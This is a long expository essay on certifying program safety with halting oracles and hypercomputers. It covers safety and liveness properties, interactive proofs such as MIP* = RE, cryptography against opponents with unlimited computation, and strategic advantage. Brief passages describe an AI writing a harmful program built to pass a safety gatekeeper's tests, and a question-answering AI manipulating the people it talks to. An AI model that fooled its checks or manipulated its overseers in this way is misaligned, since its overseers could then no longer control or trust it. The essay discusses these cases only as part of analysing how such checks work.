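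Unsafe programs that pass tests are rare unless somebody writes them on purpose. Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random programs, of which 1.6% were unsafe. Running each one for 128 steps caught every unsafe program among those whose behaviour could be settled. But an AI trying to get a harmful program past the gatekeeper would write one that passes the tests, so refusing any program without a proof of safety seems wiser than relying on tests.

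Alfonseca and colleagues reply that formal verification works only for restricted classes of programs, whereas a superintelligence would use a general-purpose language and take the state of the world as input. Their point about the language is weak, because people can prove particular programs correct even in a language that can express every program. Taking the state of the world as input is a more serious problem, because somebody has to describe the world to the checker.

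Programmers can also write a program and its proof together. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, accept that no algorithm can check arbitrary AI models. They propose building AI from a finite set of operations already proved to be aligned with their requirements, and guaranteeing that the model always halts. Gumbau Mezquita objects that this certifies one fixed system, while a general AI may rewrite itself. No algorithm can tell, for every system that is safe now, whether it will still be safe after its next change. Gumbau Mezquita concludes that only a system whose behaviour has stopped changing can have a lasting certificate. This doesn't follow, because builders could make an AI that accepts a change only if it comes with a proof of safety. Such an AI would reject some harmless improvements, as the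 gatekeeper rejects some harmless programs.

On finite hardware, every such question is decidable in principle, because a program with m bits of memory must stop or repeat itself within 2^m steps. For one kilobyte of memory, 2^m is about 10^2466. Pérez-Acle proves that no method can avoid this for every program, using a program that runs the checker on itself and does the opposite of what the checker predicts. A checker that is always right must therefore take on the order of 2^m steps for some programs, while a halting oracle would need one query.

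### "Never" takes one query

Computer scientists distinguish *safety* properties, which require that something bad never happens, from *liveness* properties, which require that something good eventually happens. A finite record is enough to show that a program has broken a safety property, so the statement "No input ever leads to a forbidden state" is Π1.

Suppose a level crossing has a sensor on each side that detects passing axles, and a controller that counts the axles on the line between them:

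```
start with count = 0 and the barrier up
when an axle enters: count = count + 1, lower the barrier
when an axle leaves: count = count - 1, and if count = 0, raise the barrier
```

The forbidden state is a raised barrier with an axle on the line. The owner of a halting oracle writes this program:

```
for n = 1, 2, 3, ...
    for each sequence of n events ("enters" or "leaves"):
        start the controller with an empty line
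        feed it the events in order, skipping "leaves" if the line is empty
        if the barrier is ever up with an axle on the line, stop
```

The query is whether this program ever stops. If it doesn't, the controller is safe for every possible sequence of trains.

If the controller can store any number, the program never stops, because the count always equals the number of axles on the line. But suppose the controller stores the count in eight bits, so that 255 + 1 gives 0. With a train of 65 four-axle vehicles on the line, the count is 4 instead of 260. Once the first vehicle leaves, the count is 0, and the barrier rises with 64 vehicles still on the line. The shortest sequence that reveals the fault has 258 events, and trying all the shorter ones first would take about 5 × 10^77 tests.

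An engineer could find this fault by reading the code, so the oracle would matter more for controllers that nobody can analyse. No ordinary method can settle every case in which a controller keeps two counts that can grow without limit, like the two piles in the warehouse.

### "Eventually" can take a stronger oracle

A controller that kept the barrier down forever would pass the safety check, so its owner would also want to check a liveness property. A typical one is "every request is eventually answered", which is Π2 because for every request there must be a time at which the answer arrives. A finite record cannot show that a program violates this property, since the answer may still arrive later. Pérez-Acle proves that deciding whether a program has this property is Π2-complete, so a halting oracle cannot decide it for every program, but a second-level oracle can.

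If a program must answer every request within ten seconds, rather than just eventually, the owner of a halting oracle can check this with one query. The requirement is a safety property, because a single late answer violates it. Deadlines would probably cover most practical needs, since an answer doesn't help someone who dies before it arrives.

Checking secrecy can also require the stronger oracle. Pérez-Acle examines programs that must publish the same report whichever of two secret memos they receive, ignoring differences in timing. Two runs may publish the same endless sequence at different speeds, so whenever a tester stops them, one report is longer than the other. Among the random programs, a 4,096-step test wrongly rejected 5,434 compliant ones, all for this reason, and longer tests did not reduce the share of such errors.

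When several programs share a processor, a scheduler decides which runs next. It is *fair* if every waiting program eventually gets to run. According to *Positive Almost-Sure Termination* (2023), David Harel proved in 1986 that deciding whether programs finish under every fair schedule belongs to a class of questions about infinite sequences that lies above the whole arithmetical hierarchy.

A pair of programs shows the difficulty. One keeps adding 1 to a number until the other tells it to stop. A fair scheduler must eventually run the second program, so the pair always settles on a number, but that number can be arbitrarily large. The pair can use such numbers to pick members of an infinite ordering, one after another, and finish as soon as a pick is not smaller than the one before. It then finishes under every fair schedule exactly when the ordering has no endless descending sequence, which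 means the ordering is a well-order. No oracle for arithmetic can decide in general whether an ordering is a well-order.

Engineers could again avoid the problem by setting a limit. If the scheduler must run every waiting program within, say, 100 turns, one halting query is enough. They would ask about a program that follows all the permitted schedules side by side and stops when all of them have finished.

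### What the owner has to put into the query

The oracle's answer applies only to the program in the query, and the owner has to write into that program what counts as harm and how the surroundings behave. A condition such as "the barrier is up with an axle on the line" is easy to write in code, but harm to people is not. Pérez-Acle notes that a forbidden operation is a specified event, not a model of harm, and Melo and colleagues treat defining a function that captures human values as a separate problem.

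Any simple rule leaves gaps. A barrier that stays down can delay an ambulance and cost a life without ever entering the forbidden state. The First Law of Robotics in Isaac Asimov's stories is meant to close such gaps by forbidding a robot to let a human come to harm through inaction. Pérez-Acle observes that this clause creates duties, and that a duty to act eventually is harder to certify than any prohibition.

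The level crossing query also assumes that each sensor counts each axle once. If the exit sensor can count an axle twice, the barrier may rise with an axle still on the line. The owner can include this fault in the query, and the oracle will then report that the controller is unsafe, but only if somebody knows that sensors can fail this way.

Exact measurement matters less for checking safety than for forecasting, because the owner of a hypercomputer can ask whether any starting state that fits the data leads to harm. In chaotic surroundings, though, those states soon lead to very different futures, so the answer would often be yes.

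People are harder to describe than sensors. One solution is to assume that people might do anything, just as the query lets axles arrive in any order. The guarantee then covers every sequence of inputs, so it holds even against a rival who uses an oracle to choose the worst possible ones.

This is too strict for many useful machines. An AI that only answers questions in text could never pass if its readers may react in any way, because some reader might do harm after any answer. A weaker guarantee would need a model of how people respond to what they read, including text meant to manipulate them. Alfonseca and colleagues cite an experiment by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky as evidence that an AI confined to answering questions could still manipulate the people it talks to.

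Checking a guarantee may require a second-level oracle if the guarantee depends on what another oracle owner's programs will do, or if a civilization's own controllers consult the halting oracle while they run.

### Unlimited computation as a research method

Nobody has a halting oracle, but some AI safety researchers begin by asking how they would solve a problem if computation were unlimited. The Alignment Forum's *Unbounded analysis* explains why with the history of chess. In 1836, the writer Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play chess, because one move doesn't follow from another as the steps of a calculation do. In 1950, the mathematician Claude Shannon described a program that would play perfectly by examining every possible continuation. Nobody could run it, but Shannon understood what a chess program has to compute, as Poe had not. It took another 47 years and several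 new ideas for the computer Deep Blue to beat the world champion.

On this view, someone who couldn't solve a problem even with unlimited computation doesn't yet understand it. Nobody knows how to write a program that would be a benevolent AI on an unlimited computer, so faster hardware can't be all that is missing. The Alignment Forum cites AIXI as a success of studying problems this way. Hutter's formula for AIXI specified an agent completely, which let people identify for the first time exactly how its aims could conflict with theirs.

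The most obvious objection is that nobody can run the programs, so mistakes are easier to miss. A page on the Alignment Forum accepts this and also warns against assuming away the hard part. For example, an AI with unlimited computation could decide whether to build a successor by simulating it exactly. But an AI that can fully simulate its successor must be larger than it, while the aim is usually to build something more capable. The page suggests adding a requirement, in this case that the AI be able to approve a successor without knowing exactly what it will do. Researchers call this the *tiling agents* problem, and the page describes the best solution so far as unsatisfactory, even with unlimited time to search for proofs. A halting oracle wouldn't solve this, because it can't check every successor that uses the oracle itself.

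Researchers can also hide a gap behind a symbol. For example, a formula for the best action might include a term for "the value of everything the agent does to its own hardware" but give no way to calculate it. The checker that Alfonseca and colleagues describe has a similar gap, since its central line is "if R(D) is harmful to humans". The gap doesn't weaken a proof that the checker is impossible, but anyone building even an imperfect checker would have to replace that line with code.

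The method works best when larger computers get steadily closer to the solution an unlimited computer would find. A chess program that looks further ahead usually plays better, and a longer search for proofs finds more of them. The method is less suited to checking that a program is safe forever, because watching the program run, for however long, doesn't show how close an ordinary computer is to the oracle's answer.

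## How one could trust a claimed hypercomputer

If a civilization opens a valve or launches a ship because an oracle has certified the software, it is trusting the oracle. In 1958 Martin Davis asked how anyone could rule out that extraterrestrial visitors might one day give humanity a device that computes an uncomputable function. Leitsch, Schachner and Svozil (2007), in *How to acknowledge hypercomputation?*, ask how the recipients of such a device could tell that it really computes such a function.

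A civilization could ask a claimed hypercomputer only finitely many questions, and an ordinary computer with a large enough table of stored answers could give the same answers. A million yes-or-no answers fit into 125 kilobytes. Testing can therefore never prove that a device is a halting oracle, though one wrong answer would prove that it is not.

Tests can still rule out particular fakes. Suppose a fake oracle runs each program for a billion steps and answers "never halts" if the program is still going. It will give the wrong answer for a program that counts to a trillion and then stops. A fake that runs programs for a quadrillion steps will pass that test, and however long a program the tester chooses, some better fake would pass too.

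The best test questions are those nobody can answer yet, because a fake could not look up the answers in published results. Testers could ask whether each of the 608 undecided six-state machines halts, seal the answers, and check them as researchers settle each case. But most of these machines probably run forever, so a fake that always answered "never halts" would score well. The informative cases would be the few machines that turn out to halt, like the one that halted in February 2026 after 30 trillion steps.

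Leitsch and colleagues also suggest timing the answers. If the device answers equally fast whether the known proof is short or very long, it probably isn't searching for proofs, though it could still be looking the answers up.

### What running the program can show

| The device's answer | What the program does | What running the program shows |
|---|---|---|
| "Halts" | Halts | The answer is right, once the program stops |
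| "Halts" | Runs forever | Nothing, however long anyone waits |
| "Never halts" | Halts | The answer is wrong, once the program stops |
| "Never halts" | Runs forever | Nothing, however long anyone waits |

If the device wrongly answers that a program never halts, somebody can discover the error by running the program for long enough. Running the program can't expose a false "halts", however long the run. Somebody might prove that the program runs forever, but no method finds such a proof in every case. The owner can also ask the device whether the program halts within a trillion steps, then within a quadrillion, and so on. If the device answers yes for a limit that is small enough, running the program that far will show whether the answer is right, but a faulty device could keep answering no.

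The same asymmetry applies to claimed digits of Omega. If the digits are too low, the total probability of the programs that have stopped will eventually exceed any value consistent with them, which proves them wrong. If they are too high, the total will stay below them forever, but no one will ever be able to conclude that it won't reach them. Leitsch and colleagues mention that people could also run standard randomness tests on the digits, but fair coin flips would pass those too.

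### Why no program can check every answer

*Designing Programs that Check Their Work* (Blum and Kannan, 1995) studies *program checkers*, which test a device's answer to one question without relying on how the device works. A checker may flip coins and ask the device further questions, but it must always stop. If the device is right about everything, the checker must accept the answer with high probability, say 99%. If the answer is wrong, the checker must reject it with the same probability.

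Checkers exist for some hard problems, but not for the halting problem. Suppose there were one, and let M be any program.

1. If M never halts, a true halting oracle answers "M never halts", and the checker accepts this at least 99% of the time. Since the checker always stops, it consults only finitely many of the oracle's answers. A finite table of those answers would satisfy it just as well.

2. If M halts, any device that answers from a table containing "M never halts" is wrong about M, so the checker accepts its answer at most 1% of the time.

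3. An ordinary computer can go through all finite tables containing "M never halts" and calculate how often the checker accepts each one. If it finds a table that the checker accepts 99% of the time, M never halts.

If M never halts, this search would eventually confirm it, and any program that could do this for every M would solve the halting problem.

### Questioning a stronger machine

A checker can only ask the device more questions of the kind being checked. An *interactive proof* allows any kind of conversation between a *verifier*, who has a modest computer, and a *prover*, who has unlimited computing power and may be dishonest.

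Suppose the question is whether two networks of points and lines are identical apart from the names of the points. If they are, the prover can show which point corresponds to which. If they are not, nobody knows how to write a short proof for every such pair. But the verifier can secretly pick one of the networks at random, scramble the names, and ask the prover which one it was. If the networks differ, a powerful prover can always tell. If they are the same, the prover can only guess, and will guess right 20 times in a row about one time in a million.

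Ji, Natarajan and colleagues (2020) summarise in *MIP\* = RE* what such conversations can establish. A single prover can establish exactly those answers that a computer could find with memory limited to a fixed power of the question's length. Finding them may take an astronomical time, but they are all computable, because the conversation is short and a large enough computer could work through every possible version of it to find the best chance any prover has of convincing the verifier.

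Two provers who can't communicate are more useful because the verifier can check their answers against each other, as detectives do when they question suspects separately. Suppose the provers claim that they can divide a billion people into two teams so that at least 90% of friendships join people on opposite teams. The verifier picks a friendship at random, flips a coin for each prover to choose one of the two friends, and asks that prover which team the friend is on. The answers must match if both provers are asked about the same person, and differ otherwise. Honest provers pass at least 95% of the time. If no division puts more than 60% of friendships across teams, any provers pass at most 90% of the time. Enough repetitions will reveal the difference without the verifier ever seeing the list of teams.

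This also falls short of the halting problem, because each prover's strategy amounts to a table with an answer to every possible question, and a computer could try all the tables.

### Two provers who share entanglement

When two particles are *entangled*, measurements on them can give results that are more strongly correlated than any prior agreement between their owners could arrange. The simplest demonstration is a game in which each of two provers receives a random bit and returns a bit. They win if their answers differ when both received a 1, and if their answers match in every other case. Sharing entangled particles raises their maximum win rate from 75% to about 85%, though it doesn't let them send each other messages.

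Entanglement gives dishonest provers new ways to cheat, but the verifier can also test for it, because provers can win some games 85% of the time only if they share it. Since there is no upper limit on how much entanglement the provers might share, a computer can search for good strategies by trying larger and larger amounts, but it can't rule out that a still larger amount would do better.

Ji and colleagues proved that a verifier can use two entangled provers to check a claim that a program halts. For any program M, they construct a game that the provers can win every time if M halts, but at most half the time if it never does. If M never halts, the provers' chance of winning 20 games in a row is less than one in a million. According to *Halting Is Poly-Time Quantum Provable* (2020), a blog post on the result, the verifier's working time depends on the length of the input and not on how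 long M takes to halt. The paper's title, *MIP\*=RE*, means that the questions such provers can settle for a fast verifier (MIP\*) are the same as those where an ordinary search can eventually confirm every "yes" (RE).

The construction has three parts.

1. Ji and colleagues found a way to *compress* games. It turns game number 2^n in a series into a new game number n that takes the verifier exponentially less work. The provers draw their own questions by measuring entangled particles, and the verifier tests whether they did this honestly. If they could win the old game for certain, they can win the new one for certain. If they could win the old one at most half the time, the same is true of the new one. Winning the new one more often than that takes at least as much entanglement as winning the old one.

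2. In game n, the verifier runs M for n steps. If M stops, the provers win. Otherwise they all play the compressed version of game 2^n.

3. The verifier plays game 1. If M halts after 1,000 steps, game 1 contains a compressed game 2, which contains games 4, 16 and 65,536, and in the last of these M stops in time. The provers can therefore win. If M never halts, the chain has no end, and winning more than half the time would take more than any finite amount of entanglement.

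The verifier does little work, but if a program halts after n steps, the provers need a number of entangled pairs that grows at least in proportion to n. For the six-state champion, that is far more pairs than the observable universe could supply. The verifier must also ensure that the provers can't communicate, for example by placing them so far apart that each must answer before a light signal from the other could arrive.

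Ji, Natarajan and colleagues (2021) describe the game as the specification for a physical experiment that could certify that a program halts. Their article, *MIP\* = RE*, is a shorter account in Communications of the ACM, published while the result was still under review. In the latest version of the full paper, they thank journal reviewers for many corrections and report that the main statement now has a formal proof in Lean.

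The game can expose a false claim that M halts, which running M cannot do. But winning the game doesn't show that the provers have a hypercomputer, since they could have learned that M halts by running it.

### Proving that a program never halts

An owner would care more about a similar test for "never halts", the answer that certifies a program as safe. Lin claims to provide one in the October 2025 preprint *MIP^co = coRE*. According to Lin, for any program there is a game that two provers can win every time if the program never halts, but less than half the time if it does halt. Ji and colleagues had left this question open, and they describe Lin as having resolved it in the latest version of their paper.

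Lin's provers need a different kind of entanglement. In the usual description, each prover holds a separate part of a shared quantum system. In the *commuting-operator* description, which some axiomatic treatments of quantum physics use, both provers act on one system, and the order of their measurements must make no difference. This description includes everything the first one allows. The 2020 result implies that the two descriptions give different results in some games, although physicists had long hoped they would always agree.

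Nobody knows whether nature allows the extra strategies, and both tests depend on it:

- If nature allows only the usual kind, no dishonest pair can pass Lin's test, but honest provers will fail it for some programs that never halt. If they could always pass, an ordinary computer could confirm that any such program never halts by searching for a winning strategy.

- If nature allows the extra strategies, honest provers can pass both tests, but dishonest ones may pass the 2020 test for a program that never halts.

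An experiment could in principle test whether provers can use the extra strategies, using a game they can win every time with those strategies and less than half the time without them. Ji and colleagues believe, but have not proved, that 10^20 possible questions and answers would be enough for such a game. Lin considers this impractical.

### Evidence and rival devices

Far simpler methods would be enough for much of what an owner needs. In *The NP genie*, Aaronson imagines a genie that can answer only by pointing to ordinary evidence, which any competent person can check without trusting the genie. The owner of a halting oracle can get such evidence by using the oracle to extract a proof one bit at a time, and can then check the proof on an ordinary computer.

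Some true answers have no usable evidence. In the comments, Aaronson noted that a counterexample to the Riemann hypothesis would be easy to check, but a counterexample to the Collatz conjecture might take far too long to verify. If the genie offers no evidence, people have to trust its claim that none exists. Evidence also can't show what kind of device produced it, because an ordinary computer that can check a proof could also have found it, given enough time.

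Leitsch and colleagues ask whether one hypercomputer may check another, and compare this to checking a computer proof of the four colour theorem with a second program. Agreement between two devices means little if they share a design flaw, so they should work on different principles.

Disagreement can be more useful, because an ordinary computer can sometimes find out which device is wrong. Suppose a program uses one kilobyte of memory, and device A answers that it halts at step T while device B answers that it is still running then. The computer asks both for the exact contents of the memory halfway to step T. If their answers match, the error lies in the second half of the run, and if they differ, it lies in the first. The computer keeps halving the remaining stretch until one step is left, then carries out that step to see which device is wrong. Since a program this small can't halt later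 than step 2^8192, this takes at most 8,192 rounds, even though nobody could ever run the program that far. The method works only if one of the devices is right.

### Whether a physical theory is enough

When an answer comes with no evidence, the owner has to rely on the theory that explains why the device works. In 2004, members of the mailing list where Davis and Ord were debating argued about whether an answer trusted in this way could count as knowledge.

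Davis argued that because people can observe only finitely many outputs, being sure that a device is a hypercomputer would be "fraught with difficulty". The mathematician Timothy Chow largely agreed, and proposed that calculations people can verify with a finite experiment give a certainty that other calculations cannot. Ord (2004), in *Re: The Myth of Hypercomputation*, saw no reason to accept this. He asked whether Chow would simply refuse the answers of a machine that people had used for 1,000 years without the most powerful ordinary computers ever finding an error, if a physics that had been stable for just as long explained how it worked.

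The philosopher Neil Tennant (2004), in *Davis's reply to Ord re hypercomputation*, went further than Davis. He wrote that if nobody can know that a device is a hypercomputer, there is no fact of the matter about whether it is one. He allowed that people might come to know that a device is a hypercomputer by reasoning from general principles and from what they can observe of its design, and he asked the other side for an account of such an argument. Chow (2004), in *Re: Davis's reply to Ord re hypercomputation*, did not go as far as saying there is no fact of the matter.

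Whether one could trust a claimed hypercomputer depends largely on whether trusting an oracle differs in kind from trusting an ordinary computer. Ord (2002) argues that confidence in any checking process can't exceed confidence in the physics behind it. *The Myth of Hypercomputation* (2004) partly concedes this, pointing out that even counting the marbles in a jar relies on physical assumptions.

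The evidence for an ordinary computer's answer is still much stronger. People can check a multiplication with a chip, an abacus or a pencil, and it would be strange if all three failed in the same way. A hypercomputer's answer that a program never halts, if it can't be proved, may rest on a single theory, and on a part of it that nobody has tested directly, such as the claim that a computer completes infinitely many steps. Some rival theory will always fit every experiment so far and imply that the device stops after 10^100 steps. Scientists reject such rivals to any law of nature as needlessly complicated. *Physics and metaphysics looks at computation* therefore reduces the problem of verifying an oracle to the problem of induction, which is how finitely many observations can support a general claim.

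Tennant's position therefore seems too strong, because it would also imply that there is no fact about whether gravity works the same way everywhere. Ord's machine would give its owners ordinary scientific knowledge, which can turn out to be wrong. The theory would need a great deal of support. Davis (2004), in *more on Toby Ord*, compares staying neutral about hypercomputers to staying neutral about perpetual motion machines.

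The visitors' device is harder to trust because it comes with no theory. Leitsch and colleagues note that people can rely on a digital computer because they can find out how it works and, at least in principle, verify its program for all inputs. With a sealed box of unknown origin, people would have only its track record. They could safely use it to find proofs and designs that they then checked themselves, but they would have little reason to stake lives on its answer that a program never halts if nobody could check that answer.

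## Secrecy and the balance of power against an opponent with unlimited computation

Even a device of unknown origin would be good enough for code-breaking, because its owner can check a recovered key by decrypting a message with it. Most encryption in use today is *computationally secure*, meaning an attacker could break it with enough computing but nobody has enough. *Information-theoretic security* holds against an opponent with unlimited computation, because the intercepted data don't contain enough information to recover the message. Smart's textbook *Cryptography* uses the theory behind this distinction to explain why historical ciphers were weak. The same theory shows which of today's methods would fail against a halting oracle.

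### What an oracle would break

In the simplest arrangement, two people share a secret 256-bit key, and a cipher uses it to scramble messages of any length. There are about 10^77 possible keys. The owner of a halting oracle can write a program that decrypts an intercepted message with each key in turn and halts if the result reads as English. The owner can then extract the key one bit at a time, as it would a design, with about 257 queries to the oracle.

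Public-key encryption lets strangers communicate privately. Each person publishes a key that anyone can use to encrypt messages to them and keeps a private key that decrypts those messages. In the RSA system, the public key contains the product of two secret primes, and anyone who learns the primes can work out the private key. If the product is 3,127, the oracle's owner can first ask whether a search for a factor from 2 to 28 would ever succeed. Six such queries, with upper limits of 28, 42, 49, 52, 54 and 53, show that the smaller prime is 53, so the other is 59. A real 617-digit product would take about a thousand queries.

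Newer public-key systems avoid factoring because a large quantum computer could do it quickly, but an oracle would break them too. Every public-key system has a program that turns random bits into a public key and a matching private key. Whatever mathematics the system uses, the oracle's owner can ask for random bits that produce the published key, then run the program on them to get a private key that works.

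Digital signatures fail in the same way. A signature is a number that only the holder of a private key can feasibly calculate but anyone can check, so an opponent with unlimited computation can forge one by trying numbers until the check succeeds. A hash function condenses a file into a short fingerprint, and its users assume that nobody can find a second file with the same fingerprint. Such files exist because there are more files than fingerprints, and an oracle would find one.

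None of these attacks needs a hypercomputer. The searches are all finite, so a machine that solved large NP-complete problems quickly would be enough.

### How much text gives a key away

If an encrypted message is short, several keys may decrypt it into sensible text, and an opponent with unlimited computation can't tell which key is right. The *unicity distance* is the message length at which only one reading is likely to remain.

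An English letter carries about 1.5 bits of information, because the letters before it make it partly predictable. A random letter carries log₂ 26, or about 4.7 bits. The difference, 3.2 bits, is the redundancy of English. Of all the strings of N letters, only about one in 2^(3.2N) reads as English. If decryption with a wrong key gives a random string, the expected number of wrong keys that produce readable text is

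2^256 × 2^(−3.2N) = 2^(256 − 3.2N)

| Length of message | Wrong keys that give readable English |
|---|---|
| 40 letters | about 3 × 10^38 |
| 60 letters | about 2 × 10^19 |
| 80 letters | about 1 |
| 100 letters | about 5 × 10^(−20) |

About 80 letters are therefore enough to determine a 256-bit key, and everything else encrypted with it becomes readable. Computer files usually reveal the key sooner. If a file begins with a standard header that the attacker knows, 32 bytes of that header provide 256 bits of evidence about the key.

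The formula is an approximation. In *Revisiting Unicity Distance*, Fangyuan Lin (2024) tested it on the simple substitution cipher, which replaces each letter of the alphabet with another. The cipher has 26! possible keys, or about 88 bits, so the formula gives a unicity distance of 28 letters. Lin found that more than 99% of 18-letter passages from six novels had only one possible reading. One reason for the lower figure is that a short message uses only part of the key. "ATTACKATDAWN" contains seven different letters, so only about 32 bits of the key affect it. The test also favours the attacker, who knows that the message comes from one of the six novels.

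Compressing a message before encrypting it removes redundancy and so increases the unicity distance. With perfect compression, every key would decrypt the ciphertext to a plausible message. But plausibility depends on what the attacker knows, and an oracle's owner could probably predict its rival's messages better than the rival's compression program does. Any predictability the program missed would help identify the key.

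### The one-time pad

Claude Shannon proved in the 1940s that a cipher called the *one-time pad* is secure against any amount of computation. Its key is random, as long as the message, and used only once. The sender numbers the letters from A = 0 to Z = 25, adds each letter of the key to the corresponding letter of the message, and subtracts 26 if the total is more than 25. With the key XMCK, the message LEFT becomes IQHD.

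An attacker who tries every key on IQHD will find that XMCK gives LEFT, MQZK gives WAIT, and every other four-letter string also has a key that gives it. The proof generalises this example.

1. For any message m and any ciphertext c of the same length n, exactly one key turns m into c.

2. All keys are equally likely, so the probability of seeing c is 26^(−n) whatever the message was.

3. By Bayes' rule, the probability of m after seeing c is its earlier probability multiplied by P(c given m)/P(c). Both of these are 26^(−n), so the probability of m doesn't change.

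An attacker who thought LEFT and WAIT equally likely beforehand still thinks so.

To keep a message perfectly secret from an opponent with unlimited computation, the key has to be at least as long as the message. Each key decrypts a given ciphertext to just one message, so if there were fewer keys than possible messages, the opponent could try every key and rule out every message that didn't appear.

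Using a pad twice is dangerous because subtracting one ciphertext from the other removes the key and leaves the difference between two English texts. Together the texts contain about 3 bits of information per letter position, and the difference supplies up to 4.7 bits, so usually only one pair of texts fits the difference. American codebreakers read some Soviet messages from the 1940s because the Soviet Union had reused pads. The key must also come from a physical random source. A program that stretches a short seed into a long key is a cipher with a short key, and an oracle would find the seed.

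A terabyte of key would encrypt about 32 years of continuous speech at 8,000 bits per second, so partners who meet once to exchange it could talk privately for decades. People who have never met could not do this without a trusted go-between.

### Detecting forgeries

A one-time pad hides a message but doesn't protect it from changes. Someone who knows that IQHD means LEFT can replace it with TMKD, which the receiver will decrypt as WAIT.

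Mark Wegman and Larry Carter showed around 1980 how to detect such changes. In a common version of their method, the sender and receiver share two secret random numbers, a and b, and agree on a large prime p. The sender splits the message into numbers m₁, m₂, ..., mₙ and attaches the tag

t = m₁a + m₂a² + ... + mₙaⁿ + b (mod p)

where "mod p" means the remainder after dividing by p. The receiver recalculates the tag and rejects the message if it doesn't match.

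A forger who sees one message and its tag learns nothing about a, because every value of a fits exactly one value of b. To change the message, the forger has to guess how the tag changes. The guess is right only if a solves a certain equation of degree n, which has at most n solutions among the p possible values. The chance of success is therefore at most n/p. For a 16-megabyte message split into a million pieces, with p = 2^127 − 1, this is about 6 × 10^(−33). An oracle could list the solutions but couldn't determine which one, if any, is a.

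The sender can keep using the same a but needs a new b of about 16 bytes for every message, however long the message is. Authentication therefore uses much less key than secrecy does. But it doesn't replace signatures, because the receiver also knows a and b and could have written the message. The sender therefore can't use the tag to prove authorship to a court, or to millions of customers downloading the same software.

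### Dividing a secret and computing together

A civilization can protect a launch code or a store of one-time pads from a single traitor by dividing it into shares. In Adi Shamir's method of 1979, the secret is the height of a random line at position 0. Suppose the secret is 7, the slope is 4, and all arithmetic keeps only the remainder after dividing by 11. The shares are the heights at positions 1, 2 and 3, which are 0, 4 and 8. Any two shares determine the line and therefore the secret. One share alone fits every possible secret equally well, so an opponent who steals one learns nothing about the secret, even with unlimited computation. Curves of higher degree allow higher thresholds, such as requiring any five of nine shares.

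People can also calculate with shares. If a second secret, 2, has slope 5, its shares are 7, 1 and 6. Each holder adds their two shares, which gives 7, 5 and 3. These are shares of 9, the sum of the secrets, and nobody has revealed either secret. Multiplication is harder and requires the holders to exchange further messages.

In 1988, two groups of researchers proved that people connected by private channels can compute any function of their private data without revealing what each contributed, even if the cheaters among them have an oracle, provided that fewer than a third cheat. Later work raised the limit to anything short of half, if the participants can broadcast to everyone and accept a tiny chance of error. They could use such a method to evaluate a treaty or a vote. It doesn't work in general for two people, since neither can rely on an honest majority. Two rivals who want to learn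 only whether both would accept a ceasefire need a third party, trusted equipment or a computational assumption that an oracle would defeat.

### Quantum key distribution

In 1984, Charles Bennett and Gilles Brassard proposed a way for two distant people to produce new one-time pads. The sender encodes random bits in single photons, choosing one of two settings at random for each. The receiver measures each photon with a randomly chosen setting. They then compare settings openly and keep only the bits for which the settings matched.

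An eavesdropper doesn't know the settings while the photons are in flight, so if she measures every photon and sends on a replacement, she uses the wrong setting half the time. Half of those replacements give the receiver the wrong bit, so a quarter of the kept bits will be wrong. If the sender and receiver compare 100 of them, the chance of seeing no error is 0.75^100, or about 3 × 10^(−13). If they find few errors, they can turn the remaining bits into a shorter key that the eavesdropper knows almost nothing about.

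In quantum key distribution, the sender and receiver must authenticate their public comparison, or an eavesdropper could impersonate each to the other. Wegman–Carter tags do this but require the two to share a short secret already, so the method can lengthen a secret but can't create one between strangers. If they authenticate with an ordinary signature instead, the key stays secret as long as nobody can forge the signature during the exchange, even if someone later builds an oracle that can.

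The devices must also work as described. In 2010, researchers used bright light to control the detectors in commercial equipment and showed that an eavesdropper could learn the whole key without causing errors. One remedy is to have the devices play the entanglement-testing game described earlier. A high enough win rate shows that the key is secret even if someone else built the devices, provided they don't leak their results. Two groups first demonstrated this in 2022, one of them with ions about two metres apart.

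Distance is the other practical problem. In 2025, Chinese researchers reported using a small satellite to share a key between Beijing and Stellenbosch in South Africa, 12,900 km apart. The satellite held the key material, so the users had to trust it.

Physically delivered pads have another advantage over quantum keys. The security proofs for quantum keys assume quantum mechanics as we know it, but a hypercomputer would need physics that nobody has discovered. In some altered versions of quantum mechanics that theorists have studied, computers could solve NP-complete problems quickly, and an eavesdropper might also be able to distinguish photons that should look alike. Shannon's proof would still hold under such physics, provided that the pads remained random and secret.

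### When only one side has an oracle

Suppose one of two equally strong civilizations acquires a halting oracle. Its lead might amount to what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a *decisive strategic advantage*, one great enough to let its holder dominate the world completely. The blog post *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* narrows this to the ability, and plausible political will, to stop everyone else from developing stronger technology while continuing to develop one's own. Both definitions come from discussions of AI, so applying them to an oracle is an inference.

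A hypercomputer would first let its owner read a rival's past encrypted messages. If the owner had recorded the traffic, it could read decades of it, and switching to one-time pads afterwards would not protect what the rival had already sent. The messages would also contain facts that no calculation could supply, such as the locations of the rival's submarines, which the rival had measured and transmitted.

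Second, the owner could forge digital signatures. Many machines install any update with a valid signature, so the owner could take control of them without finding a flaw in their software. The rival could stop accepting remote updates, but only after learning that signatures were no longer safe.

Gwern's essay *Complexity no Bar to AI* suggests the change might be smaller than this implies. It lists ways the US National Security Agency has obtained protected data without breaking the encryption, including bugged hardware, stolen keys and tapped cables. Cipher strength is often among the least important factors in keeping data secret. An agency that already reads most of its rival's messages would gain less from an oracle. Such methods could also defeat a one-time pad, for example if an agent copied it.

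Gwern mainly disputes the argument that greater intelligence would bring little power because most useful problems become so much harder with size that a better computer can solve only slightly larger ones, with slightly greater rewards and small long-term effects. Gwern replies that ordinary computers can often find nearly perfect solutions to hard problems, and that a slight edge can decide a contest. For example, the chess rating formula gives the Komodo program an expected score of 94% per game against Magnus Carlsen at his peak, which implies about a 99.8% chance of winning a five-game match if draws are ignored.

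The original argument doesn't apply to an oracle, which isn't limited by the size of a problem. But Gwern's two replies to that argument have opposite implications here. By 2007, an ordinary program had found a route through 1,904,711 cities that was at most 0.05% longer than the shortest one, so an oracle could save no more than that. Such a saving might decide a price war between shipping firms, but probably not a military conflict. An oracle would give a much larger lead where approximations are poor. In *Complexity no bar to AI*, a LessWrong discussion of the essay, a commenter defended complexity theory as a decent guide to difficulty and cited simulating quantum mechanics as a hard problem. Some weapons depend on such simulations, as do new molecules and materials.

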